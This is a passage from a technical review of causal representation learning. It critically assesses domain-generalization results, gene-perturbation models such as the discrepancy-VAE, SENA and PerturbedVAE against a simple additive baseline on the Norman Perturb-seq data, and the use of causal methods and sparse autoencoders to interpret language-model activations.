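SaCRL's gain of 18 points on the digits is large, but its score of 45.2 percent is still below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so the network must still have relied considerably on colour. A rival method that enforced the correct condition from the start scored 10.3 percent, almost exactly what colour alone would give. Knowing the causal structure therefore did not ensure that training found the stable clue.

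The gains on the other benchmarks are smaller but consistent across all twelve held-out domains. However, Behnam and Wang chose the strength of SaCRL's penalty by measuring accuracy on the test domain. A user could not do this, and ordinary training has no such penalty to tune. In their synthetic tests, the penalty's strength made a difference of up to about five points. The advantage also disappeared in the one case where they retrained the whole network. They attribute this to the test domain being photographs, which resemble the images used in the earlier training and leave little room for improvement. Retraining with sketches as the test domain would have been more informative.

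It is also unclear whether SaCRL improved accuracy on PACS because it found the right causal structure. None of the three conditions held exactly in that dataset, and the preferred condition depended on which domain the researchers left out.

### What the encoder, classifier and decoder must do

The encoder has to read brightness and tilt correctly from a picture of a bright, steeply tilted lamp, a combination it never saw in training. Dittadi and colleagues found that the value of disentanglement largely depends on whether the encoder can do this. If it can, a linear classifier can use the separated variables without having seen the combination. Generating a picture also requires the decoder to apply the brightness to the lamp as it looks at that angle, rather than overlay a bright upright lamp on a dim tilted one. Models of gene perturbation face a similar problem when they predict the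 effect of unseen gene combinations.

When correlations change, a classifier with separated variables can ignore the unstable clue, but the training data must contain evidence of which clue is unstable. A classifier trained on photographs from a single place could not learn that cows can stand on sand as often as on grass. For values beyond the training range, the encoder and decoder both need a rule that still holds there, such as the straight line for the lamp's knob, and separating the variables does not provide one.

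## Gene-perturbation models: do the learned variables match known biology?

Networks trained on gene-perturbation data group genes with similar effects, and some of these groups match what biologists already know. There is much less evidence that the causal arrows between the groups are correct. Researchers who tried to interpret a graph of these arrows in detail, in a paper published in 2025, matched several arrows to earlier findings but did not report whether a shuffled graph would have matched equally well.

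### Perturb-seq and the Norman data

Perturb-seq is a method for altering chosen genes and measuring gene activity in thousands of single cells. Researchers use CRISPR, a tool that directs a protein to a particular gene, to switch the gene off or make it more active. They usually alter different genes in different cells within one large batch. They then use sequencing to identify which gene was altered in each cell and measure how active the cell's genes are.

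Gene-perturbation data suit CRL because each altered gene gives a separate environment, and untreated cells give an undisturbed one. The test of contrastive CRL in the light tunnel had six environments, whereas a Perturb-seq experiment can have more than a hundred. The latent variables would be groups of genes that work together, often called programmes or pathways. Before-and-after measurements of the same cell are not available, so methods have to compare whole populations of cells.

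Many models use data from *Exploring genetic interaction manifolds constructed from rich single-cell phenotypes* (Norman, Horlbeck and colleagues, 2019). The experiment altered 105 genes one at a time, and more than a hundred pairs of genes, in K562, a line of human leukaemia cells. After cleaning, the data cover 8,907 untreated and 99,590 treated cells. Modellers usually keep the 5,000 genes whose activity varies most.

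### How the discrepancy-VAE works

Zhang, Squires and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions*, introduced the discrepancy-VAE, a variational autoencoder with a causal graph inside it. They assume that each perturbation changes the rule for exactly one latent variable, and that every latent variable is the target of at least one perturbation. The interventions may be soft, and nobody needs to know their targets in advance. For each perturbation, the network works in five steps:

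1. An encoder turns an untreated cell into noise terms, one for each latent variable.
2. A causal layer computes the latent variables from the noise terms, following a learned graph.
3. A second encoder receives the name of the altered gene and selects a target among the latent variables and the size of a shift.
4. The causal layer computes the latent variables again with this shift, and the decoder predicts how the cell would have looked after the perturbation.
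5. Training compares many such predictions with the real cells in which researchers altered this gene.

The comparison uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two populations. In its squared form it is

MMD² = avg k(x, x′) + avg k(y, y′) − 2 · avg k(x, y)

where x and x′ are predicted cells, y and y′ are real ones, and k is a similarity that falls from 1 towards 0 as two cells become less alike. The result is close to zero when the populations match. Training also includes the usual terms of a VAE and a penalty on causal arrows.

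Zhang and colleagues prove their guarantee in stages, assuming unlimited data and no measurement noise. If the mixing function is a suitable polynomial, the unperturbed data determine the number of latent variables and their values up to an affine transformation. If adding multiples of other variables also cannot cancel an intervention's effect on the variables downstream, the data show which perturbations share a target and which targets lie upstream of others. A third assumption rules out similar coincidences among conditional independences, so the data determine every arrow in the causal graph. The theorem also covers predictions for unseen combinations of perturbations, as long as their targets differ.

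Even then, as in other results for soft interventions, a latent variable may stay mixed with the variables upstream of it.

### Can the trained network determine the arrows?

The published network is simpler than the theorem allows. Its latent variables follow linear rules, and each intervention adds a constant to one of them. With Z for the noise terms, a for the shift and L for the combined effect of all the arrows, the model is

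U = L·(Z + a) and X = f(U)

where U is the latent variables and f the decoder. As with the dimmer lamp, a rival model can manage with the noise terms alone. It uses Z + a as its latent variables, with no arrows at all, and leaves the multiplication by L to its decoder. The first layer of an ordinary neural network can do this exactly. The two models make identical predictions, and in both of them each perturbation has a single target.

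Zhang and colleagues use a two-variable example of this kind, in which the rival model reverses the arrow, to explain why they need the assumption about cancellation. Real cells may satisfy the assumption, because their rules may be nonlinear. But a network with linear rules and constant shifts fits any data equally well with or without arrows, so the arrows it learns may depend on details of the training.

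The paper's experiments suggest this is a practical problem. In a simulation with five latent variables, Zhang and colleagues set the perturbations' targets by hand because the learned targets depended heavily on the random initialization. The learned graph had two errors with the correct targets and six after they swapped two of them, although the model predicted single perturbations about as well in both cases.

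Zhang and colleagues also trained a version without the causal layer on the Norman data. For pairs of genes, its MMD was 0.427, compared with 0.432 for the full model (lower is better). The full model did slightly better on single genes, with 0.324 against 0.348. They suggest that the causal structure may hinder the model when two genes' effects do not simply add up.

To make the graph readable, they reduced the number of latent variables until each was the target of at least one perturbation, which left seven groups of genes. They then trained the model several times and kept the graph with the fewest arrows. It linked the gene DUSP9 to MAPK1 and to ETS2, as Norman and colleagues' analysis had done. However, MAPK1 and ETS2 belong to the same group, so both links come from a single arrow in the learned graph.

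### Building pathways into the encoder

The latent variables of the discrepancy-VAE have no names. In *Interpretable Causal Representation Learning for Biological Data in the Pathway Space*, de la Fuente, Lehmann and colleagues (2025) replaced the model's encoder with one built around known biological processes from the Gene Ontology, a public catalogue of what genes do. They call the result SENA-discrepancy-VAE, after "sparse network activity". They chose 454 processes with fewer than 30 genes each, and removed those that overlapped heavily with others.

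The encoder's first layer computes one activity value per pathway:

α = σ((W ⊙ M)ᵀ · x)

Here x is the activity of the cell's genes, W the learned weights and σ an activation function. The sign ⊙ means that the layer multiplies each weight by the matching entry of the mask M:

M_ik = 1 if gene i belongs to pathway k, and λ otherwise

With λ = 0, only a pathway's listed genes can affect its value. Such lists are seldom complete, so a small positive λ lets other genes contribute too. For example, cells control proteins through a chemical change called phosphorylation, but more than 95 percent of the phosphorylation events found in human cells have no known function (Lobentanzer, Rodriguez-Mier and colleagues, 2024, *Molecular causality in the advent of foundation models*).

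A second layer combines the pathways into the noise terms of the discrepancy-VAE. The mean of noise term j is

μ_j = Σ_k α_k · δ_kj

with learned weights δ. Every pathway can contribute to every noise term. de la Fuente and colleagues chose this design because altering one gene usually affects several pathways, whereas the theorem allows each perturbation only one latent variable. A latent variable that combines many pathways can satisfy both.

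They also say the theorem recovers each latent variable up to order and scale, but Zhang and colleagues explicitly rule this out for soft interventions. The mask does not solve the problem either, because the second layer can mix pathways freely.

### What readability costs

de la Fuente and colleagues trained the models on untreated cells and single-gene perturbations, then predicted 131 gene pairs that they had kept out of training. The table gives the average MMD, where lower is better:

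| Latent variables | Original encoder | SENA, λ = 0.1 | SENA, λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 1.598 | 1.585 | 1.746 |
| 70 | 1.735 | 1.753 | 1.904 |
| 35 | 1.990 | 1.950 | 2.228 |
| 10 | 2.434 | 2.499 | 2.624 |
| 5 | 2.532 | 2.604 | 2.900 |

These values are much larger than those Zhang and colleagues report for the same kind of model and data, so the scores from the two papers are not comparable. Within the table, λ = 0.1 barely changes the error. With 105 latent variables the error is slightly lower, but the difference is about the size of the reported variation between runs. The strict mask raises the error by 8 to 15 percent.

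The setting that loses little predictive performance, λ = 0.1, is also harder to interpret. If a pathway contains ten of the 5,000 genes and all the learned weights are equal, the ten members have a combined weight of 10 at this setting, and the other 4,990 genes have a combined weight of 499. The pathway's name may then be a poor description of what its value measures, so the researchers used λ = 0 for the graph they interpret. The paper's claim that the model can be made readable with little loss in predictive performance therefore rests largely on a different version of the model from the one they read.

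A λ between 0 and 0.1 might be a better compromise. In a preliminary test with ordinary autoencoders, λ = 0.01 kept the pathways responsive to changes in their own genes and gave a lower reconstruction error than an encoder without a mask. But the main comparison on the Norman data covers only those two values.

Making the encoder easier to read raised the MMD far more on a second data set, which has 28 single perturbations of another type of leukaemia cell. With 50 latent variables, the MMD was 0.18 for the original encoder, 0.36 at λ = 0.1 and 0.57 at λ = 0. De la Fuente and colleagues suggest that the larger increase may be due to the data, in which the perturbations had weaker and more similar effects.

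### How a latent variable gets its name

The names in the published graph do not come directly from the weights that connect pathways to latent variables. The researchers first found the perturbation that changed each pathway's activity most. If the change was statistically significant and among the largest 1 percent, the pathway became a label for that perturbation's target. With 105 latent variables and λ = 0, seven of them received labels:

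| Latent variable | Perturbations that target it | Pathway labels |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | 41 | 57 |
| 53 | 25 | 10 |
| 2 | 18 | 14 |
| 12 | 9 | 10 |
| 65 | 6 | 10 |
| 15 | 1 | 1 |
| 69 | 1 | 1 |

A name such as "hydrogen peroxide biosynthetic process" therefore means that one perturbation changed the activity of this gene set more than any other perturbation did. The latent variable may also depend on many pathways not among its labels.

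To check the pathway values, de la Fuente and colleagues looked at the 37 altered genes that were among the 5,000 inputs. Pathways that contained the altered gene usually changed more than the others. For two genes, TMSB4X and LYL1, the change was more than ten times as large. They then separately tested the three genes with the most pathways and found a clear difference for LHX1 and TBX3 but not for SPI1.

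This result partly follows from the model's design. Making a gene more active raises its measured activity, and at λ = 0 the encoder computes a pathway's value only from the genes on its list. A pathway containing the altered gene would therefore tend to respond even if the network had learned nothing about how genes influence one another. The largest responses are more interesting because only one of the top six involved a pathway that contained the altered gene. Activating TBX3, for instance, strongly changed "water transport", although TBX3 is not on that pathway's list. Such results could suggest new experiments, but they could also arise because the listed genes have other functions.

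### From hydrogen peroxide to blood vessels

One arrow in the graph runs from latent variable 15 to latent variable 69. Variable 15 is the target of the gene JUN, and its only label is the production of hydrogen peroxide. Variable 69 is the target of PTPN13, and its only label is "endothelial cell morphogenesis", the shaping of the cells that line blood vessels. De la Fuente and colleagues cite earlier papers that found hydrogen peroxide stimulates endothelial cells to multiply, and conclude that their model found this relationship without supervision.

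They support two further connections in the same way. Variable 53, which has the production of catechol-containing compounds as one of its ten labels, influences variable 15. Cells can form hydrogen peroxide when they metabolise catecholamines, which belong to this class. Variable 69 is connected to variable 2, and one of variable 2's 14 labels concerns the survival of endothelial cells.

The pathway names came from the Gene Ontology through the mask, so only the arrows could be a discovery. The match with the literature is also loose, because taking shape and multiplying are different processes in a cell. More importantly, the experiment contained no endothelial cells. Other latent variables have labels such as "tooth mineralization", "retina layer formation" and "estrous cycle", none of which can happen in a dish of K562 leukaemia cells. Each label names a list of genes, and those genes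 may be doing something else in these cells.

The link between JUN and hydrogen peroxide has a similar weakness. JUN is not on the list for hydrogen peroxide production. The researchers defend the label by noting that oxidative stress makes JUN more active. That is evidence that peroxide affects JUN, whereas the label means that changing JUN affects peroxide production.

They also describe the altered genes as knocked out, or no longer working, but the original experiment made genes more active. Norman and colleagues took their gene pairs from a "gain-of-function" map, and Zhang and colleagues state that the cells underwent CRISPR activation. *Modeling interpretable correspondence between cell state and perturbation response with CellCap*, which reanalyses the same data, describes the experiment the same way.

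This mistake does not affect the prediction scores, because the network receives only the name of the altered gene and learns the shift from the data. But it does change how people should read the graph, because cells in the JUN group had more JUN activity than usual, and a biologist who imagines cells without JUN may expect the opposite effect. The labeling method cannot correct this, because it uses the size of each change but not its direction. The paper's argument that the interventions are soft also needs revision, since it relies on other genes taking over from a missing one, and no gene was missing in this experiment.

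### Would a shuffled graph tell as good a story?

A reader who looks for support after seeing a graph has many chances to find it. An arrow from variable 53 to variable 15 could match any of ten pairs of names, and an arrow between variables 41 and 2 could match any of 798 (57 × 14). The arrow from hydrogen peroxide to endothelial cells has only one possible pair, so it is the most impressive match. But the researchers displayed the ten strongest arrows and discussed only some of them, so we can't tell how many lacked support.

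A simple control would be to shuffle the arrows and have biologists search the literature for evidence for each arrow in the real and shuffled graphs, without knowing which graph was real. The success rates could then be compared. A second control would replace the pathways with random sets of genes of the same sizes, give these sets the original names, and train the model again. If the links in the new graph looked equally convincing, the original links would be weak evidence that the model had learned real biology. De la Fuente and colleagues report neither control.

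One of two other checks measured whether the arrows stayed the same when the settings changed. With five latent variables, most arrows had the same sign in at least three of the four λ settings, but random signs would do so in 10 of 16 cases. By a stricter measure, the average strength of most arrows was at least twice its standard deviation, so the graph does seem fairly stable. However, a consistent tendency in the training procedure would also produce stable arrows, so stability doesn't show that the arrows are correct.

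For the other check, the researchers sorted the pathways within the latent variables into nine broad categories, such as immune or metabolic processes. They compared each category's contribution to a noise term with the contributions of 1,000 random groups of pathways. Every category contributed significantly to several noise terms. This suggests that the network groups some related pathways, but the check does not test the arrows.

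### Why most perturbations share a few latent variables

Latent variables 41 and 53 were the targets of 66 of the 105 perturbations, and most of the 105 latent variables were not targets. The original discrepancy-VAE similarly used only eight or nine latent variables as targets when it had 35 or more. On the second data set, both models assigned all single-gene perturbations to the same latent variable.

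de la Fuente and colleagues blame the assumption that each perturbation has one target. Suppose that gene A affects pathways 1 and 2, gene B affects pathways 2 and 3, and gene C affects pathways 3 and 4. The target of gene A has to represent pathways 1 and 2 together. Gene B also changes pathway 2, so by their reasoning it must have the same target, which now has to include pathway 3. Gene C then joins as well. All three genes share one latent variable, although A and C have no pathway in common. This could explain how variable 41 came to have 57 labels, from bone formation to the defence against viruses.

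The data may also contain only a few distinct responses. *Modeling interpretable correspondence between cell state and perturbation response with CellCap* describes each perturbation as a weighted combination of response programmes. The model started with up to 50 programmes for the Norman data, but only ten remained in use after training, shared by all 236 perturbations. A small number of active latent variables therefore does not by itself mean that a model has failed. The problem with the one-target assumption is that it forces each perturbation into a single group when it may belong partly to several.

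The unused latent variables are a separate problem for the theory, which requires every latent variable to be a target. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* that most CRL guarantees assume this, whereas experiments alter only a small share of a cell's genes. Their model, PerturbedVAE, keeps separate latent variables for the parts of the cell that do not respond. GRACE-VAE, from *Causal Representation Learning from Network Data* (2025), keeps a latent causal graph but builds biological knowledge into the network differently from SENA.

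Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that assuming one target per perturbation can be too optimistic, and de la Fuente and colleagues want future methods to drop the assumption. The theorem by Lee and colleagues drops it but still requires environments that change different sets of latent variables. An experiment cannot provide such environments if all its perturbations have nearly the same effect.

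## Gene-perturbation models: predicting combinations never seen in training

A simple way to predict the effect of changing two genes at once is to add up the effects of changing each gene alone. No CRL model appears to have beaten this rule on unseen gene pairs. In November 2026, a network without a causal graph beat it on two of four scores.

### The additive rule

In the usual test, a model learns from untreated cells and from cells with one altered gene, then predicts gene activity in cells with two altered genes. The model has seen each gene altered alone, but not the two together. A good model would save many experiments. Norman and colleagues altered 105 genes one at a time. These genes form 5,460 possible pairs, of which the dataset covers only 131.

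For altered genes A and B, the additive rule predicts the activity of any measured gene as

ŷ_AB = y_A + y_B − y_0

where y_A and y_B are its average activities after each single change and y_0 is its activity in untreated cells. Suppose a gene has an activity of 2.0 in untreated cells, 3.0 after a change to A and 2.5 after a change to B. The prediction for the pair is 3.0 + 2.5 − 2.0 = 3.5. These values are logarithms, so adding the effects means multiplying the underlying amounts. If A doubles the gene's output and B triples it, the rule predicts a sixfold increase.

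Real pairs can depart from the rule. A measured activity of 3.1 would mean that the two changes partly cancel (a buffering interaction), and 4.2 would mean that they reinforce each other (a synergistic one). The rule can't predict either kind of interaction, so a more complex model could be most useful for these pairs.

### Seven deep models and no causal ones

*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared seven models with the additive rule. Five of them (scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE) are foundation models, which learn general patterns of gene activity from millions of cells before researchers adapt them to a task. The other two, GEARS and CPA, are smaller networks that predict the effects of perturbations. None is a CRL model, so the study shows how strong the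 additive rule is but doesn't test causal structure.

The researchers trained the models on 100 single-gene changes and 62 gene pairs from the Norman data, then tested them on another 62 pairs, repeating this with five random splits. Every model had a substantially larger error on the 1,000 most active genes than the additive rule did, even though the additive rule used no data from pairs.

The seven models also did no better at finding interactions than a baseline that always predicts the untreated activity. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues identified 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of an altered pair and a measured gene, or about 4 percent. They counted a model as predicting an interaction when its output differed from the additive rule by more than a chosen threshold. The baseline also predicts interactions by this measure. In the example above, it gives 2.0 instead of the additive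 rule's 3.5. For most genes, the outputs of scGPT, UCE and scBERT did not vary with the perturbation.

### The dispute over scores

One objection is that common scores favour uninformative predictions. *Needles in the Haystack* (2026) points out that only a tiny fraction of genes changes meaningfully after a perturbation, so an average prediction is right for nearly all genes and wrong for the ones that matter. Suppose 10 of 1,000 genes rise by 1 and the rest stay the same. Predicting no change gives a total squared error of 10. A model that predicts all ten correctly but is off by 0.15 on each of the other 990 has a total of about 22.3. Squared error therefore favours the first prediction, although a biologist would learn more from the second.

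Miller and colleagues (2025) made this argument in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, a reply covering 14 datasets and 13 metrics. They checked whether each metric clearly separates predictions known to be good from uninformative ones. Mean squared error often failed this check, as did the correlation between predicted and measured changes from untreated cells. Metrics that use rankings or give some genes more weight passed consistently. On those metrics, deep models beat linear models and baselines that predict the average response or the activity of untreated cells.

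The reply is much weaker for gene pairs, where the deep models beat the additive rule only "in some cases". That rule is an informative baseline because it uses the measured effects of both genes. The reply therefore applies mainly to another part of the 2025 benchmark, in which the models had to predict the effects of unseen single-gene changes and did not consistently beat an average or a linear model.

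In a November 2025 talk, *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025) listed strengths and weaknesses of each kind of score. They accepted that general differences between treated and untreated cells can inflate the correlation of changes, but noted that scoring only the most affected genes leaves out all negative examples, so a model isn't penalized for predicting changes that don't occur. They described one score for gene pairs, the share of real interactions that a model finds, as both interpretable and relevant. All seven models had done poorly by that measure.

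### A network that partly beats the rule

Newer results have changed the picture somewhat. Bendidi, Kenyon-Dean and colleagues (2026), in *OCCAM*, used a plain feed-forward network with no causal graph. Its encoder first learned from about 1.4 million gene-activity profiles, and the network also receives known gene relationships, text descriptions of genes and protein sequences. For a pair, it predicts the effect of one gene and uses the result as the starting point for the other:

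F_AB(x) = ½ · [F_B(F_A(x)) + F_A(F_B(x))]

Here x is an untreated cell and F_A the predicted result of altering gene A. Averaging the two orders makes the answer independent of which gene comes first. The network learned from 105 single-gene changes, and the researchers used 20 pairs only to decide which stage of training to keep. On the other 111 pairs, it compared with the additive rule as follows:

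| Score | Occam | Additive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of predicted and measured changes | 0.853 | 0.833 |
| Mean absolute error (lower is better) | 0.01225 | 0.01465 |
| Recovery of significantly changed genes | 0.281 | 0.283 |

The additive rule was still ahead on a fourth score, which measures how well a prediction singles out the right pair among all the tested pairs.

Occam's lead in correlation was 0.026 for the 36 pairs that departed most from additivity and 0.013 for the 36 that departed least. The larger lead suggests Occam learned something about interactions. The smaller lead may come from noise reduction. The additive rule carries over the measurement errors of both single-gene experiments, while a network can smooth some of them out. In either case, the network did not need a causal graph.

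### How PerturbedVAE separates background from response

The most direct test of CRL on gene pairs comes from PerturbedVAE. Jiang and colleagues argue that earlier causal models fail because most gene activity has nothing to do with the perturbation, and this background gets mixed into the variables that should represent the response. Their network has two groups of latent variables, background variables b and responsive variables r, with

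r := W(u)·r + V(u)·b + n(u)

x = g(b, r)

where u lists the altered genes, x is the cell's gene activity and g is the decoder. W holds the causal arrows among the responsive variables, V the influence of the background on them, and n is noise. The arrow strengths and the noise can change with the perturbation, but the distribution of b cannot.

During training, the network encodes each treated cell together with an untreated one. An alignment penalty, ‖b_treated − b_untreated‖², pushes the two cells' background variables to agree, so the effect of the perturbation has to go into r. To predict a new pair, the network computes b from an untreated cell and r with both genes marked in u, then decodes the result.

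Jiang and colleagues prove that the responsive variables can be recovered elementwise, though the background variables may stay mixed with one another. For 20 responsive variables, the theorem requires 40 sufficiently different perturbations besides the untreated condition. For each responsive variable, at least one perturbation must also cut it off from its causes, and the alignment must be perfect.

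Real data fit this last condition poorly. The theorem compares cells with the same background, but training has to pair a treated cell with a different, untreated cell. The penalty therefore also discourages differences the two cells would have had even without the treatment.

The theorem also does not determine what happens for unseen pairs. The network learns W(u) and V(u) from lists with one altered gene and then has to extend them to lists with two. The same problem arises when the lamp's knob is turned to an untested setting.

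### Errors on unseen gene pairs

Jiang and colleagues trained PerturbedVAE and four earlier models on single-gene changes and tested them on 112 pairs. The table gives the root mean squared error (RMSE) with 105 latent variables:

| Model | Causal arrows between latent variables | RMSE on gene pairs |
|---|---|---|
| SENA | Yes | 0.848 |
| Discrepancy-VAE | Yes | 0.608 |
| sVAE+ | No | 0.566 |
| SAMS-VAE | No | 0.463 |
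| PerturbedVAE without alignment | Yes | 0.463 |
| PerturbedVAE | Yes | 0.447 |

PerturbedVAE has the lowest error in this group, but in a separate comparison its error (0.4494) was slightly higher than the additive rule's (0.4424).

That gap of less than 2 percent makes the two look closer than they are. Cells with the same altered genes still differ a great deal from one another, and these errors compare predictions with individual cells. When a model predicts only an average, its error has two parts:

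(cell-level RMSE)² ≈ (RMSE of the predicted average)² + (spread of the cells)²

Jiang and colleagues also report the error of the predicted averages, which is 0.0887 for the additive rule and 0.1285 for PerturbedVAE. From the rule's figures, the spread of the cells is about √(0.4424² − 0.0887²) = 0.43, and PerturbedVAE's figures give the same value, so even a perfect prediction of every average would score about 0.43. With this spread excluded, PerturbedVAE's error is 45 percent larger than the rule's. Its predicted changes also correlate less well with the measured ones, at 0.69 compared with 0.91 for the rule.

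The spread may also explain much of PerturbedVAE's lead over the discrepancy-VAE. If we compare each generated cell with a random real one, variation in both adds to the error. Even a perfect simulator, whose cells vary as much as real ones, would therefore have an error of about √2 · 0.43 = 0.61, close to the discrepancy-VAE's 0.608. The discrepancy-VAE is trained to match whole populations using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), and this pairwise comparison would penalise it for doing so.

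A control experiment fits this explanation. When Jiang and colleagues replaced PerturbedVAE's alignment penalty with an MMD term, its error on single-gene changes rose from 0.400 to 0.549, close to the discrepancy-VAE's 0.556. The paper does not separate the effect of more varied cells from the effect of worse predictions, so the explanation remains uncertain.

### The appeal to cell-level R²

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the additive rule predicts average responses well, but argue that PerturbedVAE better preserves differences between individual cells. As evidence, they report a cell-level R² of 0.984 for PerturbedVAE. The additive rule's value is negative, which they treat as uninformative and replace with a dash.

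By their description, this score compares one predicted average per gene pair with all the individual cells, and a negative value means that the prediction is worse than the cells' own average. But no single prediction can have a lower squared error than that average. If three cells have activities of 1, 2 and 3, predicting their average of 2 gives an R² of exactly 0, and predicting 2.5 gives 1 − 2.75/2 = −0.38. The highest possible score is therefore 0, so the reported 0.984 must measure something else. We should expect a negative score from any method with imperfect predictions.

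R² would be high if it were calculated relative to the variation between genes, which is much larger because some genes are always more active than others. The additive rule would then score slightly higher than PerturbedVAE, because its squared error on the same cells is lower. The scores for average responses are similarly contradictory, since the additive rule has the smaller error but an R² of 0.643, compared with 0.997 for PerturbedVAE. The two methods' R² values were probably calculated differently, and they are not a good reason to prefer PerturbedVAE.

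The paper's other defence is that effects may be less additive elsewhere, where a more flexible model could help. This is plausible, but Jiang and colleagues, unlike Bendidi and colleagues, did not report separate results for the least additive pairs.

### Why SENA falls so far behind

SENA is a version of the discrepancy-VAE with biological pathways in its encoder. In its own paper, SENA predicted the effects of perturbing gene pairs about as well as the original model when it used a loose mask, and somewhat worse when it used a strict one. Jiang and colleagues reported an RMSE for SENA 39 percent higher than the original's, but they don't explain why.

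The gap appears almost entirely on gene pairs. On single-gene changes, SENA's error was 0.584 and the discrepancy-VAE's was 0.556 in the Norman data, compared with 0.676 and 0.673 in another dataset. The pathway encoder therefore doesn't seem to make SENA much worse at predicting the changes it was trained on.

The different scores could explain some of the disagreement. MMD is almost the same for a bad prediction and a terrible one, because its similarity is close to zero for both. For one predicted cell and one real cell at distance d, with similarity exp(−d²), the squared MMD is 2 − 2·exp(−d²). Increasing the distance from 2 to 4 raises the squared MMD only from 1.96 to 2.00, but doubles the RMSE.

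SENA might therefore overshoot on gene pairs. Both models represent a pair by shifting the latent variables twice, and the combined shift can push the decoder's input outside its training range. It is unclear why this would affect SENA more than the original model, so the cause could also be a problem with how Jiang and colleagues retrained SENA. Calculating MMD and RMSE from the same predictions would show whether the choice of metric explains the discrepancy.

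### Causal arrows or a separate background

Without the alignment penalty, PerturbedVAE still has its causal arrows, but its background variables collapse and carry almost no information. Its error on gene pairs is then 0.4626, nearly the same as the 0.4629 of SAMS-VAE, which has no arrows between its latent variables. SAMS-VAE represents each perturbation as a shift in a few of these variables and adds the shifts together, much as the additive rule does with gene activity. The arrows therefore gave PerturbedVAE no visible advantage over a simpler design.

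Alignment lowers the error from 0.4626 to 0.4474. If the spread of the cells accounts for about 0.43, alignment removes roughly half of the avoidable squared error. It also helped in a simulation with known latent variables, raising R² for the background variables from 0.66 to 0.97 and the mean correlation coefficient for the responsive ones from 0.81 to 0.86.

The benefit on real cells depended on how the researchers divided the 105 latent variables. The error of 0.4474 came from using 85 background variables and 20 responsive ones. When the two groups were about equal, or the responsive group was larger, the error was 0.4627, the same as without alignment. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from giving the background enough variables of its own.

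This is still indirect evidence about the arrows, because PerturbedVAE and SAMS-VAE also differ in other ways. A direct test would keep the alignment and set all the arrows to zero, but Jiang and colleagues did not run one. In the closest experiment, by Zhang and colleagues, the discrepancy-VAE did slightly better on gene pairs without its causal layer.

The arrows could still help people interpret the model. Jiang and colleagues matched several of them to known biology, including one from TGFBR2 to CDKN1A, a gene that restrains cell division. But this arrow links a group of 35 genes to a group of 27, so there were 945 gene pairs in which to find a match, and SENA's graph has the same problem. Jiang and colleagues say they did not intend the analysis as a comprehensive validation.

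## Applying causal methods to networks already trained

Researchers can apply CRL to a trained network by treating its internal activity as the data. In simple tests on a language model, one such method recovered known concepts more accurately than standard unsupervised methods, but classifiers trained with labels did better on real text. Work from late 2026 suggests that parts of language models may be readable without any such method.

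### Language-model activity as data

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Suppose a text about sport has a favourable sentiment. Topic and sentiment are now the latent variables, and the activations are the observed values. The mixing function maps the latent variables to the activations, so it includes both how the concepts shape the text and how the model turns the text into activations.

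Researchers leave the language model unchanged and train only a small extra network that translates its activations into concepts. This is less expensive than training a causal model from scratch. The concepts describe distinctions inside the language model, which don't necessarily match causes in the world.

Three common tools already look for concepts in activations. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a concept, such as sentiment, from them. An ablation switches off part of the model to see what changes. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) translates the activations a into a longer list of numbers φ(a), most of them zero, and back again with a decoder ψ. Training minimises

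‖a − ψ(φ(a))‖² + λ · ‖φ(a)‖₁

where the second term adds up the sizes of the numbers in the list. The hope is that each number, or feature, will match one concept.

### Three strengths of claim

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about networks by a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its main example is refusal, in which a chat model declines a harmful request. Let h be some part of the model's activity and y the event that the model refuses.

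- **Association:** h helps to predict refusal, so p(y | h) differs from p(y). A successful probe supports this claim.
- **Intervention:** setting h to a new value h′ changes how often the model refuses, so p(y | do(h := h′)) differs from p(y). Ablations support this claim for the prompts that researchers tested.
- **Counterfactual:** on one particular prompt where the model complied, it would have refused if h had been different. This claim also needs a causal model that specifies what stays fixed when h changes.

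Evidence of an association does not establish a causal effect. A probe might predict refusal from a layer that plays no part in refusing, because an earlier layer detects violent language and affects both that layer and the refusal. SAEs on their own also show only associations. A feature's description may correctly predict which texts activate it, but this does not show that the feature affects the model's output or that another SAE would find the same feature.

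Another weakness of ablations and similar experiments is that a single test can miss part of a mechanism. Suppose a model refuses whenever at least one of two internal parts is active. On a harmless prompt both are off, and switching on the first produces a refusal, so that part is sufficient. On a harmful prompt both are on, and the model still refuses when the first is switched off, so that part isn't necessary. A researcher who ran only the first test might call this part "the refusal mechanism" and overlook the other.

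Joshi, Mueller and colleagues regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems a little too pessimistic for neural networks, because anyone with a copy of the model can change one part of it and run the same prompt again. It is still hard to decide what else to hold fixed and to know whether the changed part represents the concept in question.

The researchers also compared 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. They judged that readers could take roughly half the claims to mean more than the evidence supports. The count depends on how one reads common verbs. If a paper reports that a layer "encodes" honesty, some readers will take this as a causal claim and others as shorthand for a successful probe. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues therefore attribute the problem to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings.

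Even the right kind of experiment may leave several possible answers. The paper gives the analogy of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Looking at them, weighing them or picking them up won't reveal the difference, but using a magnet will. Similarly, the concepts that researchers can identify in a network depend on which texts they can vary and what changes they can make inside the network.

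How finely the concepts need to be separated depends on the purpose. The paper suggests that affine recovery is enough for a yes-or-no classification. Block recovery may be enough for steering, which means shifting a model's behaviour by adding a list of numbers (a steering vector) to its activations. Editing individual pieces of knowledge needs elementwise recovery.

### How a sparse shift autoencoder works

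An ordinary SAE has no general guarantee that its features match individual concepts. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, obtain one by studying differences between texts. A model may represent far more concepts than it has activations per token, in which case no linear encoder could recover them all from one text. Between two texts, only some of the concepts change. The method has five steps:

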